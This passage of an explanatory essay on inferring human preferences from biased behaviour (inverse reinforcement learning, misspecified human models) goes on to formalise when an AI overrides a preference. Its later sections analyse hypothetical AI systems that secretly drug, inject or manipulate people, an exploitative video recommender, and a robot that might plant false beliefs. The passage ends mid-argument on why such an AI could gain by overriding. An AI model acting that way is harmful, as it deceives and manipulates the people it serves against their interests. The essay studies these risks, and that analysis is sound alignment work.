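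Some invented numbers show how the inference works. A meal at a café is worth 10 to both women and a doughnut is worth 4. The café is five minutes away along a street that passes the doughnut shop after three minutes. A quiet street also leads to the café but takes six minutes. Another branch of the doughnut shop is two minutes away in the opposite direction. With $k = 1$ per minute, the options at the start are worth:

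| Plan | Delay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the direct street | 5 minutes | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| Café by the quiet street | 6 minutes | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Doughnut from the nearer branch | 2 minutes | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Doughnut from the shop on the direct street | 3 minutes | 4/4 = 1 |

Alice sets off for the café by the direct street. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 4 to her and the café, now two minutes away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she goes into the shop. Beth foresees that she would end up with a doughnut if she took the direct street. That doughnut is worth only 1 to her now, so she takes the quiet street.

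Suppose an observer sees only Alice's walk, and initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer the café or the doughnut, and equally likely to be naive or unbiased. The observer also assumes that she makes a random error one time in ten, both when choosing a direction and when passing the shop. A doughnut lover, naive or unbiased, would have gone to the nearer branch, so she must have set off the wrong way by accident, and the walk has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An unbiased café lover must have gone into the shop by accident, which also gives 0.09. A naive café lover would have taken this walk without any random error, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that Alice prefers the café therefore rises from 50% to 0.90/1.08, or 83%. If the observer had not considered that Alice might be naive, it would have stayed at 50%.

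Beth's detour is even more informative. A person without the bias has no reason to take the longer street, so her choice shows both that she wants to reach the café and that the doughnuts tempt her.

The observer can make this inference because it assumes that the person's bias belongs to a short list and that impatience is part of the planner. One could instead say that Alice values a doughnut more when she can smell it, in which case she got what she wanted. Evans and colleagues showed people the same choices that they gave their model, and these people also explained the choices by systematic errors. The experiment is evidence that the model captures how people judge each other, but it cannot show that those judgements are correct.

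Later researchers modelled other limits in the same way. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues treat a person as someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. An observer with this model can recognise a goal even when the person's actions fail to achieve it.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In a 2017 blog post, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans examine what happens when the right bias is missing from the list. They consider someone who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and an observer tries to infer how much the person values finishing.

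A person without the bias who values finishing at more than 1 would do the work on the first day, but someone who discounts hyperbolically might wait. Suppose finishing is worth 2.5 and the reward arrives a day after the work. With $k = 1$ per day, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and the plan to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. The writer therefore puts off the work each day until the last, and does it then because the only alternative is to miss the deadline.

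Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of a writer who put off a task until the last day. One assumed that the writer was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, this observer was very confident that the writer did not care about the task. When the writer finished on the last day, the observer attributed the whole record to heavy noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started, despite nine days of evidence. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that the writer did not care.

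An observer who is wrong about what a person knows can also misread what that person wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer who assumes they remember them may conclude that they enjoy resetting them.

Predictive accuracy may not reveal such an error. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another observer who knows about the goal, but slightly misunderstands how the work leads to it, could easily predict fewer days correctly. If we chose between the two observers' models by accuracy, we would choose the wrong reward function, and an assistant that used it would look for more boring work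 for the person.

In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models of human behaviour, including perfect and noisy rationality, to tolerate a false assumption. A model tolerates a false assumption if the inferred reward function is still equivalent to the true one for a given purpose, such as having the same best policy.

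One such condition is that the person chooses their best action more often than any other in every state. The formula for noisy rationality always gives the highest value to the most frequent action, so an observer who uses it will find the right policy for such a person, even if their errors are very different from those the formula predicts.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines how large the errors can become. The evening example suggests that they can be very large. Suppose someone with the would-be exerciser's rewards thinks only about the present evening, and so watches television when unfit and exercises when fit. An observer knows every reward except that of exercising when unfit, which is really −2, and assumes that the person plans rationally with a discount factor of 0.9. For such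 a planner to refuse to start exercising, the first session must be bad enough to outweigh all the later benefits, so the observer concludes that its reward is −8 or less. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, the conclusion becomes −98 or less. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer cannot use it to determine which discount factor is right.

### When errors reveal more than success

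In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the effects of right and wrong models across many biases. They simulated eight kinds of irrational planner, each by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation. For example, lowering the discount factor makes the planner short-sighted, and inflating the probabilities of good outcomes makes it optimistic.

An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy did very badly, sometimes worse than an observer who made no inference at all. A wrong model can cause this by making the observer confident in a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues scored an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so higher scores are worse. With 64 equally likely reward functions, an observer who learns nothing scores ln 64 ≈ 4.2, while one who becomes sure of a wrong answer and gives the true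 one a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a large one is too far away for them to consider. The observer who assumes noise concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

The model was useful even when it was imperfect. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed the errors were noise. So did an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

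Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person whom the observer models correctly can reveal more than a perfectly rational one. *Mutual information* explains why. If $\theta$ stands for the person's reward function and $\pi$ for their policy, it is

$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi).$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the policy, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. The difference is the most that anyone could learn about the reward function from the policy.

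Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions, under which exercise is better than television by 1, 2, 3 or 4. An observer needs two bits of information to identify the true one. A perfectly rational person exercises every evening under all four, so their behaviour provides no information about which is true. A noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ exercises on 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of evenings, so an observer who knows these frequencies exactly can identify the true reward function. The errors are informative because they become rarer as exercise becomes more valuable. Chan and colleagues prove that this difference in information can be arbitrarily large, since for any number of reward functions there are situations where noisily rational behaviour fully identifies the true one while rational behaviour provides no information.

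They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The driver's choice gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

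Bias can also hinder inference. In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality made inference easier than perfect rationality did, given enough data and the right strength of bias, but many other strengths made it harder. The hurdle from the evening example, for instance, makes a would-be exerciser look the same as a television lover. Chan and colleagues also accept that benefiting from a person's irrationality requires a precise model of it.

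### Learning the planner from examples

If no one can write down the right biases, a computer might learn them from behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Two of the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. A third was short-sighted, and two more were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, that a move would take them where they intended. A sixth had no bias, and a noisy copy of each brought the total to twelve.

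Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network* as the planner. The layers of this neural network repeat a rational planner's calculation, which works out the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. Training can adjust the details of the calculation until the network's choices match the person's. After the planner is trained, the same method can adjust the rewards instead, until the planner produces the observed behaviour.

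The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann rules out doing this without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in all similar environments. They then tried two ways of supplying the rest:

- **Known rewards on some tasks.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 grids where the rewards were known, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
- **A near-rational starting point.** The network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner. Training then adjusted the planner and the unknown rewards together, so that the planner departed from rationality only where the behaviour required it.

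They measured success by how much of the best possible true reward a perfect planner obtained when optimizing the inferred rewards. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate a rational or noisily rational person, then kept the network fixed.

| Simulated person | Assumed rational | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
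| No bias | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner improved results by seven to ten percentage points on average compared with assuming noisy rationality. But the network only approximated planning, which lowered its results. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality, the result for the unbiased person rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods for each of the five biased people without noise, even though its assumption about them was false. It did much worse with noise, falling to 8.7% for two of the noisy people. A slightly wrong but exact model was therefore the better choice for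 consistent people, and the learned planner was safer when the observer did not know how noisy they were.

Without the near-rational start, joint training obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward, but it best predicted what the unbiased person would do after the walls moved, getting 72.4% of actions right compared with 63.6% with the near-rational start. The exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. This is partly because several moves from a square may be equally good, so a wrong prediction is often harmless. Even so, the results support Christiano's warning that the model that best predicts a person may be useless for helping them.

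### People who are still learning their tastes

These methods all assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same, but someone who has just joined a film service may not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. The person knows how much they enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only which films they chose.

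The weakest assumption they consider is that the viewer has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. This assumption is enough to find the viewer's favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who recommends whatever the viewer chose last time loses at most 1 more in total than the viewer does.

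The assumption reveals nothing else about the viewer's tastes. Someone who chooses a thriller every time has no regret if thrillers are the only films they enjoy, and also none if they enjoy every genre equally. No amount of data can separate the two cases, so the observer would not know what to recommend when the thrillers ran out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get much stronger results by assuming that the viewer becomes noisily rational. The higher the viewer currently estimates a film's value to them, the more often they choose it, and these estimates approach the true values. Early experiments then matter less and less, and the observer can infer the viewer's tastes from how often they choose each genre overall. If a viewer settles into 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and $\beta = 1$, they value thrillers ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than comedies and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 more than documentaries.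 If the viewer learns at a typical rate, observing a hundred times as many choices reduces the observer's average error to about a tenth.

This result allows for a viewer who starts out ignorant but learns from experience. It does not cover a lasting bias, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the viewer must eventually judge the value of every option correctly for it to hold.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

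Another approach assumes a limit on how much reward people lose through their errors, without describing the errors themselves. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper bound on each person's regret. The observer then keeps every reward function under which nobody's regret exceeds their bound.

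The person on the sofa, who watches television every evening, has a regret of 6 if they have the would-be exerciser's rewards and 0 if they have the television lover's. If their true rewards are the negatives of these, the regret is 15.8 or 30 respectively. A bound of 10 on regret therefore excludes both negated reward functions and keeps the two sensible ones. A bound of 5 also excludes the would-be exerciser's. The choice between these bounds determines whether we still consider it possible that the person wants to exercise, and we cannot tell from their behaviour which bound is correct.

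The bound needs a fixed scale, because halving every reward also halves the regret. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. A reward function that values everything equally still satisfies every bound, since nobody has any regret under it. To avoid selecting it, they choose, from the reward functions that satisfy the bounds, the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

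The method is most useful when people have different weaknesses. In one experiment, simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 portals, each knowing how to use only one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues scored the truly best routes under the inferred rewards and measured how far they fell short of the highest possible score. The shortfall was 0.389 with one traveller and 0.043 with 20, although no traveller was better than the others. A maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward function to all the routes together, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. It gives high rewards to whatever the travellers do often, including the detours that most of them take because they do not know how to use a portal.

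They tested the same idea with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred rewards ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A score of 50% would indicate no preference between the two solutions.

The experiments do not show how to obtain the bounds for real people. When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This works if there is an independent measure of success, as there is in arithmetic. To measure success in how someone spends their evenings at home, we would already need to know what they want.

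### Foresight that varies with the situation

People look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this into a model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* and tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway.

The model contains several planners that share one reward function. In the road-crossing task, each planner adds up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. This differs from exponential discounting, in which no discount factor, however low, produces a cut-off after a fixed number of steps. Another part of the model sets each planner's weight in each situation. Inference is possible because Kim, Jeong and colleagues assume that a person's wants stay the same and only their foresight changes. Without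 this assumption, a change in someone's behaviour near a car could mean either that they are planning less far ahead or that they want something else.

The model predicted 64.7% of actions correctly in the crossing task and 71.8% on the motorway. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards did better than both, with 68.9% and 79.4%.

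These scores are weak evidence of whether the model found what people wanted, for the reason Shah's experiments made clear. The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions did. The rewards inferred with variable foresight had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's rewards in the crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, or about as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better model of how people plan, with little change in what the model inferred they wanted.

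Kim, Jeong and colleagues checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295. After adjusting for people's performance, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant. Impulsive people adjusted their foresight more when a vehicle was near, but this was clear only on the motorway. The questionnaires offer some support for the planner but do not test the inferred rewards.

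### Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer might learn more by changing what happens to a person than by only watching. Biechy and colleagues test for confirmation bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. They also prove that someone with this bias can keep choosing an inferior option forever, so experience may never correct the person's judgement. In their simulations, such a person had 17 times the regret of an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. The method for people who are still learning their tastes would therefore wrongly infer that this person prefers the inferior option.

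The test worked quickly in simulation. When the observer could make the person keep choosing the same option, 16 rounds were enough to separate biased people from unbiased ones fairly reliably. When the observer had to wait for the person to choose that option, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person suffered about 10 deliberate failures instead of 16.

These results depend on a detailed model of the person. The observer assumes that the person has either this particular bias or none, and that they choose by *Thompson sampling*. That is, they draw a random success rate for each option from their current beliefs, then pick the option with the highest rate. Someone who persists out of habit or loyalty, or with good reason to expect better luck, could look biased.

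We also cannot yet say that intervening identifies a bias that watching would miss. The proof that watching is not enough concerns people who misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate, and intervening by making options fail may not expose their misperception either. Intervening exposes confirmation bias, but Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could detect it too.

Biechy and colleagues do not recommend the test for real users. They argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that a safe version would need consent, low stakes and genuine evidence against the favoured option. Sixteen failures in a row would also drive many people away. An unbiased person who stayed would learn to avoid an option that may have been good for them, because the observer had made it fail.

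## What it means for an AI to override a preference

An observer who makes someone's favourite option fail is already changing that person's behaviour. An AI could go further and deceive, drug or threaten them. The model of planners and reward functions already covers these cases, because a person's policy includes what they do in situations an AI has created. One entry in the policy might be "chooses television when unfit", and another "transfers the savings when a convincing voice claims to be the bank".

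### The injection example

Armstrong's blog post *Rationality and overriding human preferences: a combined model* describes an AI that can secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. The person chooses a feast if left alone and more heroin if injected. Both choices belong to a single policy, so we can ask which planner-reward pairs fit it.

The post considers three reward functions. Under the *pleasure* reward, heroin is worth 1 and the feast 1/3. The *enjoyment* reward includes only pleasure that people would commonly accept as genuine, so the feast is worth 1/2 and heroin 0. The *twisted* reward equals the pleasure reward if the AI injects the person and the enjoyment reward if it does not.

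There are also two planners, one of which is fully rational. The other, which we can call the *forced* planner, is rational unless the AI injects the person, in which case it chooses heroin regardless of the reward function.

Three of the six combinations fail. With either planner, the pleasure reward wrongly predicts that the person will choose heroin without an injection. The rational planner with the enjoyment reward wrongly predicts a feast after one. The other three fit:

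| Planner | Reward function | What the pair claims | Value if the AI injects | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Twisted | The injection changes what the person wants, and they pursue it well | 1 | 1/2 |
| Forced | Twisted | The injection compels the person to take heroin, which happens to be what they now want | 1 | 1/2 |
| Forced | Enjoyment | The person still wants the feast, but the injection compels them to take heroin | 0 | 1/2 |

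An AI that accepted either pair with the twisted reward would inject the person, but one that accepted the pair with the enjoyment reward would not.

Armstrong notes that the disturbance could instead be the lack of an injection. The person could want heroin, and their rationality could fail when nobody injects them. This pair combines the pleasure reward with a planner that always chooses the feast unless the AI intervenes. It also fits the behaviour, and it implies that leaving the person alone gives them a reward of 1/3 when they could have had 1.

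The twisted reward and the forced planner both have two parts, because any explanation of the person's change in behaviour has to put the division somewhere. Simplicity is therefore unlikely to settle which explanation is right, though the twisted reward may look contrived. We also can't reject every reward function that depends on circumstances, since people want an umbrella when it rains and not when it is dry, without anyone having manipulated them.

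### Override as regret

Most people would say that the AI in this example has overridden the person's preference for the feast. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this judgement in an appendix to their paper. Suppose a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy. Under their Definition 11, an AI's action *overrides* $R$ if it puts the person in a situation where their policy has high regret under $R$. With the forced planner and the enjoyment reward, the person gets 0 after the injection but could have had 1/2, so the injection is an override with a regret of 1/2.

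To cover manipulation in general, the appendix adds a switch to every state. When the switch is off, the person follows their ordinary policy, which the appendix assumes is the best one for $R$. When it is on, they follow the best policy for another reward function, $R^a$. The AI acts only once, at the start, when it sets the switch and chooses $R^a$. In this model, propaganda, drugs and forced brain surgery are ways of turning the switch on. The twisted reward is now $R$ when the switch is off and $R^a$ when it is on. As before, three pairs fit the person's behaviour.

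In the model, an override changes neither the person's planner nor their reward function. The forced planner already includes the fact that this person takes heroin after an injection. The override appears only as behaviour that serves $R$ badly. One could object that the AI has then reduced the person's rationality and left their preferences alone. Armstrong answers that the two are related, because behaviour that serves one reward function badly will serve some other one better. The AI has in effect made the person pursue that other one.

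The definition can be applied only after someone has chosen a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the reward function can be used to detect overriding, but this works only for an observer who already has the right reward function. Under the twisted reward, the injected person gets 1, the most they could have had. Their regret is therefore zero, and an AI that had settled on the twisted reward would find no override.

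A simulation of a video recommender shows how much depends on this choice. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, gave each video five features that appeal to a user's preferences and five that exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches a video to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

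where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is its distance from their irrationalities. A recommender that knew everything about its users and aimed only to be watched succeeded about 77% of the time. Its users received an average reward of about −2.4, on a scale where doing something else is worth 0. A recommender that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded only 46% of the time but gave an average reward of about 3.

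The formula treats the two distances the same. If we relabelled the love of cliffhangers as a preference and the taste for certain storylines as a weakness, the user would watch the same videos with the same probabilities. The first recommender counts as exploiting its users only because Gorman and Armstrong decided which features were preferences.

### Three ways to measure an override

Even after we choose a pair, we can measure an override in several ways. Let $V_R^{\pi}(a)$ be the value, under $R$, of what the person does after the AI takes action $a$, and let $V_R^{*}(a)$ be the value, under $R$, of the best they could do after it.

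Armstrong's post uses what we can call *local regret*. It compares the person's behaviour with the best available in the situation that the AI has created:

$$V_R^{*}(a) - V_R^{\pi}(a).$$

The paper uses *comparative regret*, which compares the AI's action with the best action the AI could have taken:

$$\max_b V_R^{\pi}(b) - V_R^{\pi}(a).$$

The two are equal in the paper's model because the switch changes the person's behaviour but not their options, and because a person left alone already acts optimally.

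The post also suggests a third measure, *responsiveness*, which is whether the person's behaviour after the AI's action would change if their reward function were different. After the injection, the forced planner chooses heroin for every reward function, so the person's behaviour no longer depends on what they want.

The measures give different results for the twisted reward. Local regret is zero whether or not the AI injects the person. Under comparative regret, leaving the person alone counts as the override, because they get 1/2 and an injection would have given them 1. Responsiveness depends on the planner. With the forced planner, even someone who hated heroin would have taken it, so the person has lost control of the choice, although the result happens to suit them.

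Some less dramatic cases separate the measures further:

- An AI throws away the feast and leaves a sandwich, worth 1/5 to the person, and soup, worth 1/10. The person eats the sandwich.
- A shopper usually buys shoes worth 4 to them. An informative advertisement would lead them to a better-fitting pair worth 6. A manipulative one would sell them a pair worth 1 by falsely claiming that it is waterproof.
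- The would-be exerciser with the hurdle watches television every evening, and the AI does nothing.

| What the AI does | Local regret | Comparative regret | Does behaviour still respond to wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injects someone who wants enjoyment | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Throws away the feast | 0 | 3/10 | Yes |
| Shows the informative advertisement | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shows the manipulative advertisement | 5 | 5 | Yes |
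| Leaves the would-be exerciser alone | 6 | 6 if it could have got them to exercise, 0 if not | Yes |

The examples use different scales, so the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between them. For the same reason, "high" in Definition 11 has no meaning until someone sets a threshold.

Throwing away the feast removes an option but has no local regret, because the person makes the best of what remains. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, takes a matching approach. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Limited circumstances do not count as disempowerment in this sense, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values can be empowered.

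But if local regret were the only test, an AI could remove whatever a person wanted without counting as overriding their preference. Comparative regret rules this out. Responsiveness rules it out only in the extreme case where the AI leaves a single option. If only the sandwich is left, the person will eat it whatever they would have preferred, and responsiveness can't distinguish this lack of choice from compulsion.

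Armstrong and Mindermann give informative advertisements as an example of legitimate influence and manipulative ones as an example of override. In the shoe example, both kinds of regret distinguish the two by their result, not their method. If a fake countdown panics the shopper into buying the better-fitting shoes, the regret is zero even though the advertisement is manipulative.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Outcome harm* occurs when manipulation leads people to believe or do something against their interests. *Process harm* occurs whenever someone tries to get around another person's reasoning, even if nothing bad follows. Regret can capture only outcome harm. Responsiveness might detect the countdown, if the countdown makes people buy the shoes regardless of what they want. But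 it does not detect the lie about waterproofing, because that lie works only on people who want waterproof shoes. If the lie had led the shopper to buy the better pair, none of the three measures would have detected it.

Adding a definition of manipulation to the model would be difficult because researchers disagree about what manipulation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice. A common test is whether an influence bypasses a person's reasoning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test misses some cases of manipulation and wrongly includes other things, such as believing what someone tells us, which we often do without conscious thought.

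*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: the system's incentives, its intent, how covertly it acts and how much harm it does. Regret concerns only the harm. The injection in Armstrong's example is secret, but the regret would be the same if the person had asked for it.

**Incompetence.** The would-be exerciser has a local regret of 6 even though the AI has done nothing to them. Responsiveness gives a more natural answer here. If exercise were worth 10 to this person every evening, it would be ahead of television by 9, enough to clear the hurdle, and they would go. Armstrong makes the general point that an incompetent person's behaviour changes a great deal with their reward function, even if it never serves that function well.

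Responsiveness is also the hardest of the three to check, because it depends entirely on the planner that the observer has assumed.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop a similar idea into a measure of human power. They start from a model of how a person would behave given each of many possible goals, and calculate how likely the person would be to attain each one. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Before the injection, the person can have either the feast or heroin, whichever they want, so they have one bit. Afterwards, they take heroin whichever they want, so they have zero bits.

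This measure does not require guessing which goal the person has, and it also reflects lost options. For example, cutting a menu from four dishes to two lowers it by one bit. But it still requires a planner, and it can favour deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot maximising human power might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain.

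### The missing default

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural zero. An AI's failure to make a person perfectly rational also counts as an override. Under comparative regret, how much an action counts as an override depends on what else the AI is able to do. An assistant that can only leave the would-be exerciser alone has a regret of 0 for doing so. If it acquires a drug that would make them exercise every evening, the regret of leaving them alone rises to 6, although nothing in the person's life has changed. Secretly giving them the drug would then have a regret of 0.

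Armstrong's post defends this consequence on the grounds that an AI that had worked out what we wanted and then watched us fail to get it "wouldn't be a success in its role". That is a good reason to fault the AI, but not to say it overrode our preferences. The definition puts neglecting someone in the same category as drugging them, and an AI told to avoid overrides would have to use the drug if nothing gentler worked.

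Philosophers have a similar problem in distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses it with a *default utility*. On its definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is worse than an alternative and also below the default. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

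We could borrow this idea and measure an override by how far the AI brings a person below a default $d$:

$$\max(0,\; d - V_R^{\pi}(a)).$$

For the would-be exerciser, let $d$ be 10, the value of their evenings without the AI. Then neither leaving them alone nor helping them exercise is an override. Making them exercise only when they are unfit has a value of −5.8, so it is an override of 15.8.

Whether an AI overrides a preference, and by how much, depends heavily on the default. Gorman and Armstrong's exploitative recommender gives its users −2.4. If the default is the 0 they would get by doing something else, the override is 2.4. If it is the 3 the well-meaning recommender would have given them, the override is 5.4. A recommender that gave its users 1 would override their preferences by the second standard but not the first.

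Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about. For example, a waiter can expect a tip in the United States but not in parts of Europe.

Carroll and colleagues discuss using a person's initial state as the default for judging influence on their mind. But people change anyway, often for the better, and this default would count a news service as harming its readers by keeping them well informed. An alternative is to use people's estimated *natural shifts*, meaning how they would have changed without the AI. This seems better, but it treats every other influence as acceptable, including other people's manipulative advertisements. Sharma and colleagues in effect use the person's starting point but count only changes for the worse. They consider an interaction disempowering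 to the extent that it moves someone towards false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions against their values.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, uses a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines would then not count as harming a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. *Counterfactual harm* objects in turn that a default utility can fail to count a theft as harm. If Alice robs Bob, but her action has other effects that leave him as well off as he would otherwise have been, he has not fallen below the default utility. Under the same test, an AI that manipulated people and then compensated them would not count as harming them.

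### What mental integrity would add

A default prevents neglect from counting as an override. But if the AI secretly drugs the would-be exerciser and so raises the value of their evenings from 10 to 16, that does not count as an override either. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann say the main problem is that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) compares three accounts of the human right to mental integrity. The first is a right to control one's own mental states, but nobody fully controls these, since thoughts and desires mostly arise unbidden. The second prohibits only direct and harmful interference with the brain without consent, so it would permit secretly stimulating someone's brain to make them happier. Ligthart prefers the third, a right against any significant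 mental interference without consent, even if the interference is indirect, harmless or beneficial.

To represent such a right, the model would have to distinguish between AI actions that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the AI tells the would-be exerciser about a class and they decide to attend every evening. In the model, this has the same value, and so the same regret, as drugging them so that they attend. The two actions differ in whether the person knew what the AI was doing, agreed to it and could have decided otherwise.

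An account of manipulation would explain only part of what it means to override a preference. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* describes a hypothetical neuroscientist who secretly changes someone's beliefs by stimulating their brain. On some influential accounts, this is manipulation only if it leaves the person with a false, irrational or otherwise faulty state of mind, but it seems wrong even if the new beliefs are true. *Enslaving Minds* similarly points out that coercion and direct changes to the brain can violate a person's mental autonomy without being manipulative.

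A penalty in the reward function would not fully supply the missing element, because a right is supposed to do more than add one more item to the total. If $R$ subtracted 3 for drugging the person without consent, the drug would still be worth giving, because the gain of 6 is larger. A single sum of rewards merges two questions that Ligthart separates: whether an interference infringes the right, and whether something else, such as medical necessity, justifies it.

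Some preferences about one's own mind are also hard to express as rewards. *Preferences over non rewards* describes a religious believer who wants to go on believing and avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure their deity would protect them from doubt if they ever looked into such arguments. We could treat the avoidance as something the believer wants or as an error in their planner. An AI that showed them the arguments would be overriding a preference in the first case and helping them to think in the second.

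Consent is difficult to add for a similar reason. Saying yes is also part of the policy, so an AI that can change what people do may be able to change what they agree to. Someone who has just had the injection may well consent to another. Their agreement is better evidence if they gave it before the AI influenced them, but someone still has to decide which earlier influences to accept, and that is another choice of default.

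## Why an AI that serves inferred preferences may gain by overriding them

An AI that knew a person wanted the feast would have no reason to inject them with heroin. But the person's behaviour also fits the twisted reward, under which they want whatever the AI has made them want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in their appendix that an AI trying to serve the person may therefore gain by overriding their preferences, even if it thinks the twisted reward is very unlikely to be correct.

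### A small chance of a larger reward

As before, let $R$ be the person's ordinary reward function, which they maximise perfectly when left alone, and let $\pi^a$ be the best policy for the reward function $R^a$ that the AI imposes. The AI assigns probability $\epsilon$ to the twisted reward and $1 - \epsilon$ to the ordinary one.

The two reward functions agree about a person who is left alone, so leaving them alone is worth $V_R^*$ for certain. Overriding is worth, on average,

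$$\epsilon V_{R^a}^{*} + (1-\epsilon) V_R^{\pi^a}.$$

The first term covers the case where the person really does now want what the AI imposed, and gets it. The second covers the case where they still want what they wanted before, and the imposed behaviour serves it less well. Overriding beats leaving them alone if

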